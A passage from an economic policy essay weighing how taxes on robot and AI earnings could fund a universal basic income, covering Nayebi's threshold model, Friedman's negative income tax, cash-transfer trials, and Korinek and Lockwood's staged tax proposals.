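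Ellison may have been including the work that goes into the materials, such as cutting timber and driving trucks. Robots could take over that work too, which would increase the saving. But workers receive only about 56% of income in the whole economy, so 80% still seems too high for an ordinary house.

Suppose Ellison is right about the 80%, and a house sells for $500,000, of which $400,000 pays for labor and $100,000 for everything else. At first, the government collects $102,000 in tax on the labor, at an effective rate of 25.5%. Robots then take over all of the work at no cost, and the government taxes their earnings at 40%, close to the rate needed to fund the smaller payment in the first row of the earlier table.

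| Price after the robots | Buyer saves | Robots earn | Tax at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Nothing | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| $100,000 | $400,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Ellison's promise that houses will become dramatically cheaper corresponds to the bottom row, where the buyer saves $400,000 but the government loses $102,000 in labor taxes and has no money for a universal income. His promise of a high income paid for by robots requires something closer to the top row, where the builder keeps the saving and houses cost as much as before. Even at the middle row's price, the tax would have to be 51% just to replace the lost labor taxes, leaving nothing for a universal income.

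Both promises can partly come true, in different industries or even in the same house. But the same dollar of savings cannot go to both the buyer and the robot's owner. Competition between builders determines how the two split the savings, as it did for the call centers and their clients.

Farming shows how small a share of the economy an automated industry can become. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. Machines do most of the field work, and food takes a much smaller part of household budgets. Farms now account for only about 1% of GDP. If a government had chosen in 1900 to fund itself with a tax on farm machinery, its tax base would have shrunk relative to the economy as mechanization succeeded. The gains went mainly to consumers, through lower food prices, and to the other industries where they spent the savings.

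The buyer would likewise spend or save the $400,000. If it goes to restaurants, music teachers and nurses, much of it becomes wages, which Ellison's proposal, read literally, would stop taxing. A tax on value added would still collect some of it, because that tax applies wherever the buyer spends the money. This is a strong practical reason to prefer Montoro's version of the proposal to Or-El's.

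### How far a smaller payment could go

Ellison could reasonably reply that if robots make most things cheap, people will need fewer dollars, so a universal income could buy a lot without being large in dollar terms. He doesn't make this argument in either account.

Consider someone who lives on $12,000 a year and spends $8,000 of it on things that robots could make or do. The other $4,000 is the part of their rent that pays for the land under the home. If the robots' products become 80% cheaper, the $8,000 falls to $1,600, and the same standard of living costs $5,600. Paying that amount to 340 million people would cost $1.9 trillion a year instead of $4.1 trillion, so cheaper goods would cut the cost of the universal income by more than half without any tax being collected.

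Some of the government's costs would fall too. If robots build schools and repair roads for less, the government would need less money to replace the labor taxes that now pay for them. Other costs are fixed in dollars. The federal government pays nearly $1 trillion a year in interest on its debt, and it raises Social Security benefits when prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall.

Prices in general are not falling yet. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that the price index for consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 2.1% in the third quarter. Average prices may never fall much, because the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation. If robots greatly lowered the prices of half of what people buy, the Fed would try to keep spending high enough for other prices and incomes to rise. GDP in dollars could then keep growing, but the machines' share of it might still shrink, as farming's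 share did, while people spent more on whatever machines can't supply cheaply.

Land is the most important example. Robots can build a second house as cheaply as the first, but they can't make more land near a good school or the beach. Suppose a town has 100 plots and 100 families, and each family has $500,000 to spend on a home, including $400,000 for construction. If construction drops to $80,000, every family has $320,000 to spare. If they use it to outbid one another for the best plots, the money goes to the landowners, and a home with its land costs almost as much as before.

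That outcome isn't certain. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models what happens to such scarce things when AI makes other goods cheap, and finds that their owners gain only if automation frees resources that people don't use up buying more of the cheap goods. If the 100 families all order houses five times the size, they spend the same on construction as before and have nothing extra to bid for land. The paper's results come from simulations of an invented economy, so they don't show how often this condition holds. It seems likely to hold for housing in places where few new plots are available, because most families don't want a house five times the size.

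An equal payment gives nobody an advantage in such an auction, because rival bidders receive it too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly points out that adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the dollar gaps between people unchanged. Only the tax can narrow those gaps. A tax on robot earnings would miss the gains of the town's landowners, but Altman's proposed land tax would reach them.

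If the rent for land in the earlier example doubles to $8,000, the person needs $9,600 a year instead of $5,600, and the national cost goes back up to $3.3 trillion, which is still less than $4.1 trillion. So falling prices help, but they help least with rent, which is often the hardest part of a poor household's budget to cut.

A tax on AI profits could also raise more money if chips and electricity stay scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds that owners of computing power keep earning more than their costs only as long as computing capacity limits how much AI can do. If data center construction catches up with demand, there will be less profit to tax, and customers will get the gains.

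### Nayebi's capability threshold

The best-known attempt to estimate when AI could pay for a basic income is *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, by the computer scientist Nayebi (2025). It calculates how productive AI has to become, compared with earlier automation, for the government's share of AI profits to cover the payment. The payment is $12,000 a year for each American adult, which Nayebi puts at 11% of GDP.

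The model's assumptions about jobs are deliberately pessimistic. Machines do 42% of all tasks, people do the rest, and no new kinds of work appear. The tasks depend on one another, so a large improvement in the automated ones is worth less if the human ones don't keep up. The government receives 14.5% of the income from AI, about the effective US corporate tax rate, after subtracting the cost of running and training the AI. In the central case this cost seems to be 60% of the income, a figure Nayebi takes from an estimate of OpenAI's margins.

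Written in words, the condition is

threshold = (payment ÷ (government's share × what is left after costs × AI's initial share of GDP))^0.66

The exponent measures how easily machines can substitute for people. Nayebi's other values, for saving, wear and productivity growth, imply an initial share of about 14.1%. Then 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.4 × 0.141) is about 13.5, and 13.5 to the power of 0.66 is about 5.6. This gives Nayebi's main result, that AI must become five to six times as productive as earlier automation.

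Nayebi then works out when that could happen. If AI's productivity doubles every year, it passes the threshold around 2028. If it doubles every two years, the date is 2031; every five years, 2038; and every ten years, 2052. These dates are illustrations, because nobody has a good measure of AI's productivity across all the tasks in an economy. The doubling times in Nayebi's examples range from seven months to about nine years, depending on the measure.

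Raising the government's share from 14.5% to a third lowers the threshold to about three times. Increases beyond a half lower it less and less. If operating costs are 75% of the income instead of 50%, the threshold at the current tax rate rises from about five times to about eight.

The main result has a serious flaw because it requires AI to earn more than the whole of GDP. If the government receives 14.5% of the 40% that remains after costs, it gets 5.8 cents of each dollar that AI earns. The payment costs 11% of GDP, so AI would have to earn about 190% of GDP to fund it. The formula allows this impossible figure because Nayebi holds the ratio of machines to output fixed while AI improves. With these values, AI's income equals the whole of GDP once AI is about 3.6 times as productive as earlier automation, so the assumption doesn't make sense beyond that point. Even if costs were only 50%,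 the government would get at most 7.25% of GDP.

A one-third government share could still fund the payment, but only if AI earned about 83% of GDP. With a half share, AI would need to earn 55%. These figures are slightly too high, because the government can also tax the income that operating costs provide to others, such as chipmakers and electricity companies. Even so, the model implies that no level of AI productivity could fund the payment at today's tax rates, so the government would have to take a larger share. This conclusion is much less optimistic than Nayebi's abstract, which presents the payment as affordable "without additional taxes."

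In a revised version, retitled *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi is more careful about that share, warning that a levy may raise the official rate without raising revenue if it drives companies abroad. The model leaves out such responses, so it can't identify the best rate.

Nayebi also finds that a basic income is easier to fund when few companies supply AI, because limited competition keeps prices and profits high. Most of the change comes as the number of suppliers rises from one to between three and five, and beyond about ten, an extra competitor makes little difference. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size isn't, because at Nayebi's baseline values a monopolist's pure profit alone would equal the whole of GDP.

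The revised version advises governments to claim a larger share of AI profits as they make the market more competitive, and does not recommend monopoly. A larger share can make up for lower profits only up to a point. A government that takes 15% of a monopolist's $100 billion profit collects $15 billion. If competition cuts the profit to $20 billion, the government has to take 75% to collect the same amount. If the profit falls below $15 billion, even taking all of it would raise less. In either case, customers pay at least $80 billion less.

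## Paying the money out: negative income tax or equal payments

The two main ways for a government to pay out the revenue from a tax on machine labor are an equal payment to everyone and Milton Friedman's negative income tax, which pays only people below a set income.

### Friedman's negative income tax

Friedman worked out the negative income tax in the early 1940s, according to *Welfare without the Welfare State* (Zamora Vargas, 2022). It became widely known after he proposed it in *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) as a remedy for poverty, in an argument that did not involve automation.

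Friedman liked private charity but thought it would fall short, because anyone distressed by poverty benefits when somebody else pays to relieve it. People might give willingly only if they knew everyone else would too, and a tax ensures that. He wanted to give people cash because they were poor, whatever their age or occupation. He opposed minimum wages and farm price supports, which try to help the poor by interfering with prices.

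In 1962 the federal income tax exempted the first $600 of each person's income. Friedman suggested that anyone with a lower income should receive part of the difference, for example half. A person who was $100 short would get $50, and a person with no income would get $300, a little over $3,000 in today's money. The ordinary income tax would fund the payments, and the same tax office would run them.

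Friedman meant his plan to replace what he called the "rag bag" of existing measures. He estimated that these cost $33 billion in 1961, including Social Security benefits, aid to dependent children, public housing and farm price supports. He calculated that the same money, divided among the poorest tenth of households, would have lifted them above the average income. This comparison overstates the case for his plan, because much of the $33 billion went to retired people who had paid into Social Security and expected a pension.

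Friedman later opposed a version of his own idea when he criticized President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan before Congress in 1969, because it would have added a negative income tax to the existing programs instead of replacing them (Moffitt 2003, *Milton Friedman, the Negative Income Tax*). With overlapping programs, a mother who earns an extra dollar could lose 50 cents of her negative income tax, 24 cents of food assistance and 30 cents through higher rent in public housing, leaving her 4 cents poorer.

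In *Free to Choose* (1980), Milton and Rose Friedman acknowledged that it would cost too much to make generous payments that shrink slowly as people earn more. They proposed paying less than existing welfare did, which is far below a high income for everyone. They accepted that some families would lose money, and they left families with special needs to private charity.

### The formula and the equal payment

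The payment under a negative income tax is

payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

The guarantee is what a person with no earnings receives, and the withdrawal rate is how much the payment falls for each extra dollar earned. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing gets $20,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $10,000, and someone who earns $40,000 gets nothing. Suppose people pay a 50% tax on earnings above $40,000.

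Suppose the government instead sends everyone $20,000 and taxes all earnings at 50%. The table compares the two schemes for five people.

| Earnings | Negative income tax | Equal payment and flat tax | Money left under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Receives $20,000 | Receives $20,000, pays nothing | $20,000 |
| $20,000 | Receives $10,000 | Receives $20,000, pays $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $40,000 | Neither receives nor pays | Receives $20,000, pays $20,000 | $40,000 |
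| $60,000 | Pays $10,000 | Receives $20,000, pays $30,000 | $50,000 |
| $80,000 | Pays $20,000 | Receives $20,000, pays $40,000 | $60,000 |

Each person's final income is the same under both schemes, and each person keeps 50 cents of an extra dollar earned. But the government pays out $30,000 under the negative income tax and $100,000 under the equal payment. The other $70,000 goes to people who return it in the same year through higher taxes. Comparing only the spending would make the equal payment look more than three times as expensive.

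An equal payment is easier to run when incomes change. A cook who loses her job in March needs money in April, and a negative income tax helps her in time only if the tax office learns of her loss within weeks. An equal payment would already be arriving every month, and the government could settle her taxes later. But a negative income tax has a smaller budget figure, which is an advantage for politicians and may explain why Friedman's version has appealed to people who want a small state.

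### When wages disappear

Suppose machines take over half the work of the five people in the table, halving each person's earnings, and later take over the rest. The country still produces $200,000 a year, but the income that used to be wages goes to machine owners outside the group.

| | Wages | Machine income | Negative income tax payments | Tax from the five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $200,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
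| Halfway | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Afterward | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

In the last row, none of the five people has any earnings, so each receives the full $20,000 and the negative income tax has become an equal payment. The taxes that paid for it are gone by the halfway point, when nobody earns more than $40,000. Friedman's plan therefore distributes money but does not provide a new source of it.

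The money has to come from the machines' owners. A 50% tax on their income would raise $50,000 at the halfway point and $100,000 afterward, which is what the payments cost. The figures match because a flat 50% tax raises $100,000 from $200,000 of income no matter who earns it. A government that taxed machine income as heavily as wages could fund the scheme throughout, as long as the owners didn't move their income abroad or stop investing.

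If Ellison literally means to stop taxing work, he has to reject a negative income tax and send everyone the full amount, because withdrawing 50 cents of the payment for each dollar earned has the same effect on a low-paid worker as a 50% income tax. Halfway through the change, equal payments would cost $100,000, which is all of the machines' income. They would also give $20,000 to a surgeon who still earned $500,000 and no longer paid tax on it.

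The United States has a large program that resembles Friedman's, the Earned Income Tax Credit, which adds to low wages through the tax system. Moffitt writes that it became more generous than anything Friedman imagined. But only people with earnings can receive it, so a worker who lost all paid work to a machine would lose the credit too.

### Trials of plain payments

An unconditional payment can lead people to work less because they need the wages less. A negative income tax also discourages work by reducing how much people gain from each hour. Most recent trials have paid people a fixed amount without raising their taxes, so they measure only the first effect. Their results therefore apply better to Ellison's proposal, read literally, than to a universal income funded by taxes on wages.

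The most informative of these trials is OpenResearch's, which Sam Altman helped fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. For three years from November 2020, two nonprofits paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the others.

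According to figures revised in January 2026, the larger payment reduced labor market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so payments of $12,000 a year left a household roughly $8,600 better off.

Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in recipients' job quality and no clear increase in new businesses, although some supporters had hoped that recipients would hold out for better jobs or start businesses. Or-El opens an account of Ellison's vision by picturing readers at the beach, with a good book or with their children while robots do the work. Recipients in the study did spend most of their extra time on leisure, but they did not spend noticeably more time on childcare. They reported greater well-being in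 the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

A German trial found even smaller effects on work. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. The payments had no measurable effect on employment, although the sample was too small to rule out a change of up to five percentage points in either direction. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% more of them enrolled in training or education. All participants lived alone and none was unemployed at the start, so they weren't the people most likely to need such a payment.

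American cities have run many smaller trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 that paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that assigned people at random and reported employment, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, and half of the trials paid 151 people or fewer. In the four that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. Those four deserve more weight, though researchers lost track of 55% of the participants in the largest, in Los Angeles.

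Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The Economic Security Project, which published *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), has funded cash trials itself. Its report draws on more than 40 trials and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The report includes weaker study designs and participants' own accounts, and it emphasizes how many programs saw full-time work increase, a count that gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000.

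A single small trial can't settle much, as the one in Alameda, California, shows. The city paid 150 people $1,000 a month for two years. Corinth and Mayhew, who had only the trial's interim results, recorded a 7-point fall in employment. The final report, the City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), found no detectable reduction in overall work or hours, although some recipients had moved from full-time to part-time jobs. About 35% of recipients had more than $500 in savings, compared with 12% of those who weren't paid.

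Alaska has paid nearly every resident a permanent yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Because the whole state receives the money, their result includes any jobs that the extra spending creates, which a trial with a few hundred recipients would miss. Another study cited by Corinth and Mayhew found moderate reductions in work. The dividend is small, however, at $1,606 in 2019, or $134 a month.

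None of these payments comes close to a high income, and the nearest evidence on large sums comes from lotteries. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American winners whose earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the household figure in the OpenResearch trial. Lottery winners are an unusual group, and a Swedish study found a smaller effect. Still, if a government paid everyone $50,000 a year, people might respond more strongly than they did to $12,000.

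### Trials of a negative income tax

Between 1968 and 1982, the US government tested Friedman's negative income tax in four experiments. By Munnell's figures, they enrolled about 8,700 households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Gary in Indiana, and Seattle and Denver. The guarantees ranged from half of the poverty line to well above it, and the withdrawal rates from 30% to 80%. Compared with their counterparts outside the program, husbands worked on average 119 fewer hours a year, wives 93 fewer and single mothers 133 fewer, or about two to three fewer hours a week.

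The experiments had serious flaws. Families could raise their payments by hiding earnings, which made the fall in work look larger than it was, and many families dropped out. A reanalysis by Riddell found that the paid and unpaid groups in Gary and Seattle weren't comparable to begin with. It estimated reductions in work in New Jersey, Denver and a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba that were larger than earlier researchers had found, but it also found that people in Manitoba became happier. It rejected a much-publicized finding that the payments had broken up marriages in Seattle and Denver.

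Later analysis of the same data showed that single mothers in Denver and Manitoba who were already on welfare worked more under the negative income tax. This fits Friedman's reasoning, because the old welfare rules had let them keep very little of what they earned. Whether a negative income tax encourages work therefore depends on what it replaces.

A lower withdrawal rate doesn't always encourage work. In Seattle and Denver, husbands in families with a guarantee of $4,800 worked 29 fewer hours a year when the rate was 70% and 165 fewer when it was 50%. Moffitt explains how this can happen. At 70%, the payment reaches zero when a family earns about $6,900, but at 50% it continues until earnings reach $9,600. The lower rate gives the poorest families more reason to work, but it also extends payments to better-off families, who can then afford to work less.

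The closest modern test took place in Barcelona between 2017 and 2019. *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, 2025) compares 822 poor households that the city chose by lottery to receive payments with 378 that received none. A family of four could get up to €1,297 a month. After about two years, the main recipients were 22% less likely to work than their counterparts in the other group, and the difference lasted for at least six months after the payments ended. Employment fell most among women and parents, which suggests that some gave up jobs to look after relatives.

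Some of the Barcelona households lost a full euro of payment for every euro they earned, while others lost 25 to 35 cents. Employment fell about twice as much among those who lost the full euro. The city enrolled only households already below the income limit, so Verlaat and colleagues could not observe the better-off families that a lower rate would attract in a citywide program. Their result is strong evidence against taking back every euro, but it doesn't show that 30% is a better rate than 50%.

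### Evidence from an economy that still has jobs

In all of these trials, outside donors or a distant treasury paid a few hundred or a few thousand people, and the recipients' neighbors didn't face a noticeable tax increase. When OpenResearch paid 1,000 people spread over 19 counties, landlords had no reason to raise rents. If everyone received $1,000 a month, some landlords might, and employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant work. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that such economy-wide effects are hard to predict.

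Most participants could also find work if they wanted it. American unemployment was below 4% for much of 2022 and 2023, so researchers could measure how many people chose to work less. In the economy Ellison describes, many people would not have that choice because no employer would need them. A 4-point fall in labor force participation would do little harm to production there, and might even help by leaving more of the remaining jobs for people who wanted them.

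It would be more harmful during the transition, when a country would run short of nurses and electricians if many of them quit before machines could replace them. The trials are the best evidence available for those years, and they suggest that modest payments reduce work by a few percent.

The trials show much less about how a payment changes people over a lifetime. A recipient who knows the money will stop after three years has a good reason to keep a job. Corinth and Mayhew point out that a permanent, universal payment could change how much education people get and how they think about work, and that trial results may not carry over to an economy that AI has transformed. A child born into such an economy might never train for a job, and no experiment has followed people long enough to find out whether that would make the child unhappy.

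### Children, immigrants and existing benefits

If children count as full recipients, a yearly payment of $20,000 gives a couple with two children $80,000. Most governments would probably pay less for a child, since another child costs a household less than another home does. Barcelona adjusted for this by paying a single person up to €663 a month, so four people living apart could have received €2,652, about twice what a family of four got. That gives people a reason to live apart, or to claim that they do, though Verlaat and colleagues found no significant change in household size. Paying each adult the same amount removes that incentive, and inspectors no longer need to check who lives with whom.

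A universal basic income could go to all "citizens or residents" (*Welfare for the 21st century*, 2026), and the choice between the two affects millions of people. If only citizens qualify, an immigrant cleaner who loses her job to a robot gets nothing, even though the tax is supposed to share the gains from such robots. Immigrants without the payment would also have to accept jobs that citizens could refuse. If all residents qualify, a high payment would attract people from countries without one.

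A waiting period is one compromise, and Barcelona required two years of registered residence. Alaska first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982. The state now requires a full calendar year of residence.

It is harder to decide whether the payment should replace existing benefits. Replacing them saves money and avoids the combined withdrawal rates that Friedman complained about. But a disabled person may need far more than $20,000 for care, and a year of dialysis costs several times that. A sensible government would keep public health insurance and disability support, and let the payment replace part of the pensions and cash benefits that serve the same purpose. Retired people would object if their pensions fell by as much as the new payment, since they would gain nothing.

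A payment can make poor people worse off if the government doesn't also change the rules of other benefit programs. The OpenResearch trial excluded people who lived in subsidized housing or received disability benefits, because they might have lost that support as a result of the extra income. Illinois passed a law so that participants could keep food assistance, cash welfare, child care assistance and Medicaid. Texas protected only Medicaid and help with energy bills. A national program would need similar changes to federal law and to the laws of all 50 states.

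### Cash or shares in a public fund

A government could also give people part ownership of the machines, as Altman suggested in 2021 when he proposed distributing company shares. Shareholders gain when profits rise, without waiting for the legislature to raise a payment. The idea suits an economy in which most income goes to owners, because everyone would own shares.

The main obstacle is the amount of wealth required. If shares pay 4% a year, a person needs $300,000 in shares to receive $12,000 a year. For 340 million people that is $102 trillion, about twice what Altman thought all American companies were worth in 2021. A fund could reach that size only over decades or if share prices rose enormously, so it can't replace cash for people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

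People might also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed money or didn't expect the shares to be worth anything. A government can forbid sales, but then the shares amount to a right to a yearly payment. Alaska uses that form, in which the state owns the fund and residents receive cash but have no stake they can sell.

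Alaska also shows that a fund doesn't guarantee a steady income. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. To help close a budget gap, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money in 2016. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for funds like any other spending. The fund was still worth tens of billions of dollars, but residents had no legal right to the amount set by the old formula.

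### Dependence on the state

Critics on the right have long argued that a guaranteed income would make people dependent. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, argued in *For a New Liberty* that a negative income tax would make welfare "easy" and automatic, and so draw more people into it. Most recipients in the trials kept working, which partly answers his objection. A fair reply is that habits change slowly, and people who grew up with the payment might behave differently.

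The objection changes if machines do the work, as in Ellison's economy. People would then depend on payments because there were few jobs to take, not because of their character. The danger is that they would rely on the government for nearly all their income. Unlike workers, who can strike or move to another employer, they would have only one payer and nothing to withhold from it. A government that wanted to silence its critics could threaten to stop their payments.

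Friedman had the opposite worry, that recipients would have too much power and a majority would vote to pay itself out of a minority's taxes. He saw no solution except "the self-restraint and good will of the electorate". He was counting on most people paying and a few receiving. If a small number of machine owners paid for everybody else, that safeguard would be gone, and the owners would have a strong reason to spend money on preventing such a vote.

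One reply is that people without a guaranteed income already depend on employers. The philosopher Preiss argues in *Why Friedman's free market needs basic income* that, on Friedman's own principles, markets aren't free until people can say no. Someone with $20,000 a year can turn down a dangerous job or leave an abusive boss. This argument is good while employers still need workers, but much weaker when they don't, because the ability to refuse a job is of little use to people who aren't offered one.

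A better reply is that many people already live on public money without losing their political voice. Politicians are afraid to cut Social Security, for example. An equal payment to everyone would have even more defenders, and it would give officials less power over each recipient than welfare programs that require them to judge who deserves help. But retired people vote in a country where others still work and pay taxes, and nobody knows how much influence they would keep if hardly anyone worked or paid taxes.

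A constitution could help by requiring equal payments and forbidding the government to stop them as a punishment, much as it protects the right to vote. Fixing the amount would be riskier, because the government would still owe each person the promised $20,000 even if machine income fell by half. A fixed share of the tax on machine labor would rise and fall with machine income, so recipients would have to accept payments as uneven as Alaska's.

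## Phasing the change in over a decade or more

Ellison's plan would have to work during the change as well as after it. For years, a government would tax a growing amount of machine labor while most adults still lived on wages. Ellison said only that the change will come within our lifetimes, so lawmakers would have to set the schedule.

### Moving too early or too late

Suppose machines that do people's jobs earn 5% of American GDP, about $1.65 trillion a year. If Congress taxes that income at 20% and halves its taxes on work, it gains $330 billion and gives up about $1.75 trillion. Kansas made a smaller version of this mistake in 2012, when it cut its income tax and exempted most of the profits that business owners report on their personal returns. The governor promised that growth would make up for the lost revenue, but it didn't. Far more owners claimed the exemption than officials had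 predicted, and in 2017 legislators reversed most of the cuts over the governor's veto.

An early tax can also slow the technology's development. Suppose a farm robot saves $5,000 a year now, and a better model will save $50,000 a year a decade from now. A yearly charge of $6,000 per robot would stop farmers from buying the current model but not the better one. But without those early sales, the manufacturer may never develop the better model. A tax on profit does less damage because the owner owes nothing on a robot that earns no profit.

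If Congress moves too late, people lose their wages before any payment reaches them, and the harm can last. Goldman Sachs finds that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find a job, with the biggest effect on those 35 and older (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

But payments can start much faster than taxes. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, and the first relief payments, funded by borrowing, reached bank accounts about two weeks after Congress approved them. A new tax needs forms, software, auditors and advance notice. Australia announced its goods and services tax in 1998 and took almost two years to begin charging it, in July 2000. A government can therefore wait to see whether people need a universal income, but it should prepare the tax in advance.

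### The American labor market at the end of 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November, which is low by historical standards (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Hiring was weak, but there was no sign of mass layoffs.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or discharge each month. The count excludes hiring freezes and workers who quit and were not replaced. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, because chief executives may find it easier to blame AI than poor sales. In a separate count by the outplacement firm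 Challenger, Gray & Christmas, layoffs attributed to AI peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those months, so the number of layoffs attributed to it must also depend on other factors.

Goldman also estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and the estimate isn't comparable with the layoff count. Still, this construction has created a lot of paid work, and the government taxes those wages.

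A shortfall in jobs is better evidence of AI's effect on employment than layoffs are. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI caused the whole gap, 1.5 million jobs is only about 1% of American employment.

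The labor share matters more for Ellison's tax because it shows how much income governments can still tax as wages. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001. Most of the decline therefore came before generative AI. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth is close to the average since the 1940s, and it would probably be faster if machines were already replacing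 workers on a large scale.

These figures show that the government would give up a still largely intact tax base if it abolished labor taxes now, though they can't refute a forecast about the coming decades.

Forecasters disagree about how automation will affect jobs. The McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though 6 to 16 million workers may have to change occupation. Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). It also thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers and finds that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that pattern holds,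 the labor market could look calm for years and then change within months, so a law that raised the tax on fixed dates would probably raise it at the wrong time.

### Korinek and Lockwood's stages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood tie taxes to the state of the economy instead of to dates. They distinguish two stages, preceded by a period of preparation.

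| Stage | What happens | Suitable taxes and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Most people still live on wages | Public funds that own shares in AI companies |
| Stage 1 | Work brings in less income, but people still do the consuming | Consumption taxes, including on AI and robot services sold to households |
| Stage 2 | AI systems produce most output and reinvest much of it | Taxes on AI systems' capital, including computing power and robots |

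In Stage 1, a consumption tax reaches every dollar people spend, whether it came from a salary or robots. It also leaves the reward for saving unchanged if the rate stays constant. With a 25% tax, $125 buys $100 worth of goods today. Someone who saves that $125 at 5% interest can buy $105 worth next year, so the reward is still 5%. A 20% tax on the interest would cut the reward to 4%.

Labor taxes become less useful in the meantime. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most they can raise, as a share of output:

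maximum revenue = labor share ÷ (1 + response × labor share)

The response measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If the response is 0.5, the maximum is 44% of output with a labor share of 56%, and 26% with a labor share of 30%. At a labor share of 10%, the maximum is under 10% of output, even with a tax rate of 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of 37.5% to replace all American taxes, because consumption is about two thirds of income. By the same arithmetic, replacing the $3.5 trillion of federal labor taxes would require a rate of about 16%, and paying everyone $12,000 would add another 19 percentage points. If prices rose by the full 35%, the $12,000 would buy what about $8,900 buys today. These rates assume that the tax covers every purchase, which no country's consumption tax does.

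A switch to consumption taxes is hard on retired people, who paid income tax while they worked and would pay again when they spent their savings.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice fits Montoro's version of Ellison's proposal, a tax on value added, better than Or-El's, a tax on what robots produce. They advise against taxing robots and computing power in Stage 1 because that discourages investment. But they also describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that supports an early robot tax because it can encourage inventors to build tools that help workers instead of machines that replace them. This stops working once labor has lost most of its value, so a special robot tax makes most sense early on. The best robot tax rate also falls over time in Rebelo and colleagues' model.

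Stage 2 is more speculative. If AI systems ran companies and put nearly all their earnings into more data centers and power plants, a government would have little wage income or household spending to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI systems' capital to a growing tree, from which a government can harvest more now or more later. In their basic model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best tax is 11%, so neither figure is a reliable guide for a legislature.

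Korinek and Lockwood also prefer gradual change to radical reform after a disruption. This is a judgment rather than a result of their model, which keeps tax rates constant over time. Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) that governments responded to past economic shifts with major new taxes, "sometimes belatedly". Taxes take time to set up, which is a good reason to start sooner. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no role in the analysis, though AI companies would benefit from the advice to exempt business use of AI.

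### An illustrative sequence

The timetable below is an invented example that neither Ellison nor Korinek and Lockwood proposed. The tax in this example applies to value added minus wages, and firms can deduct investments immediately.

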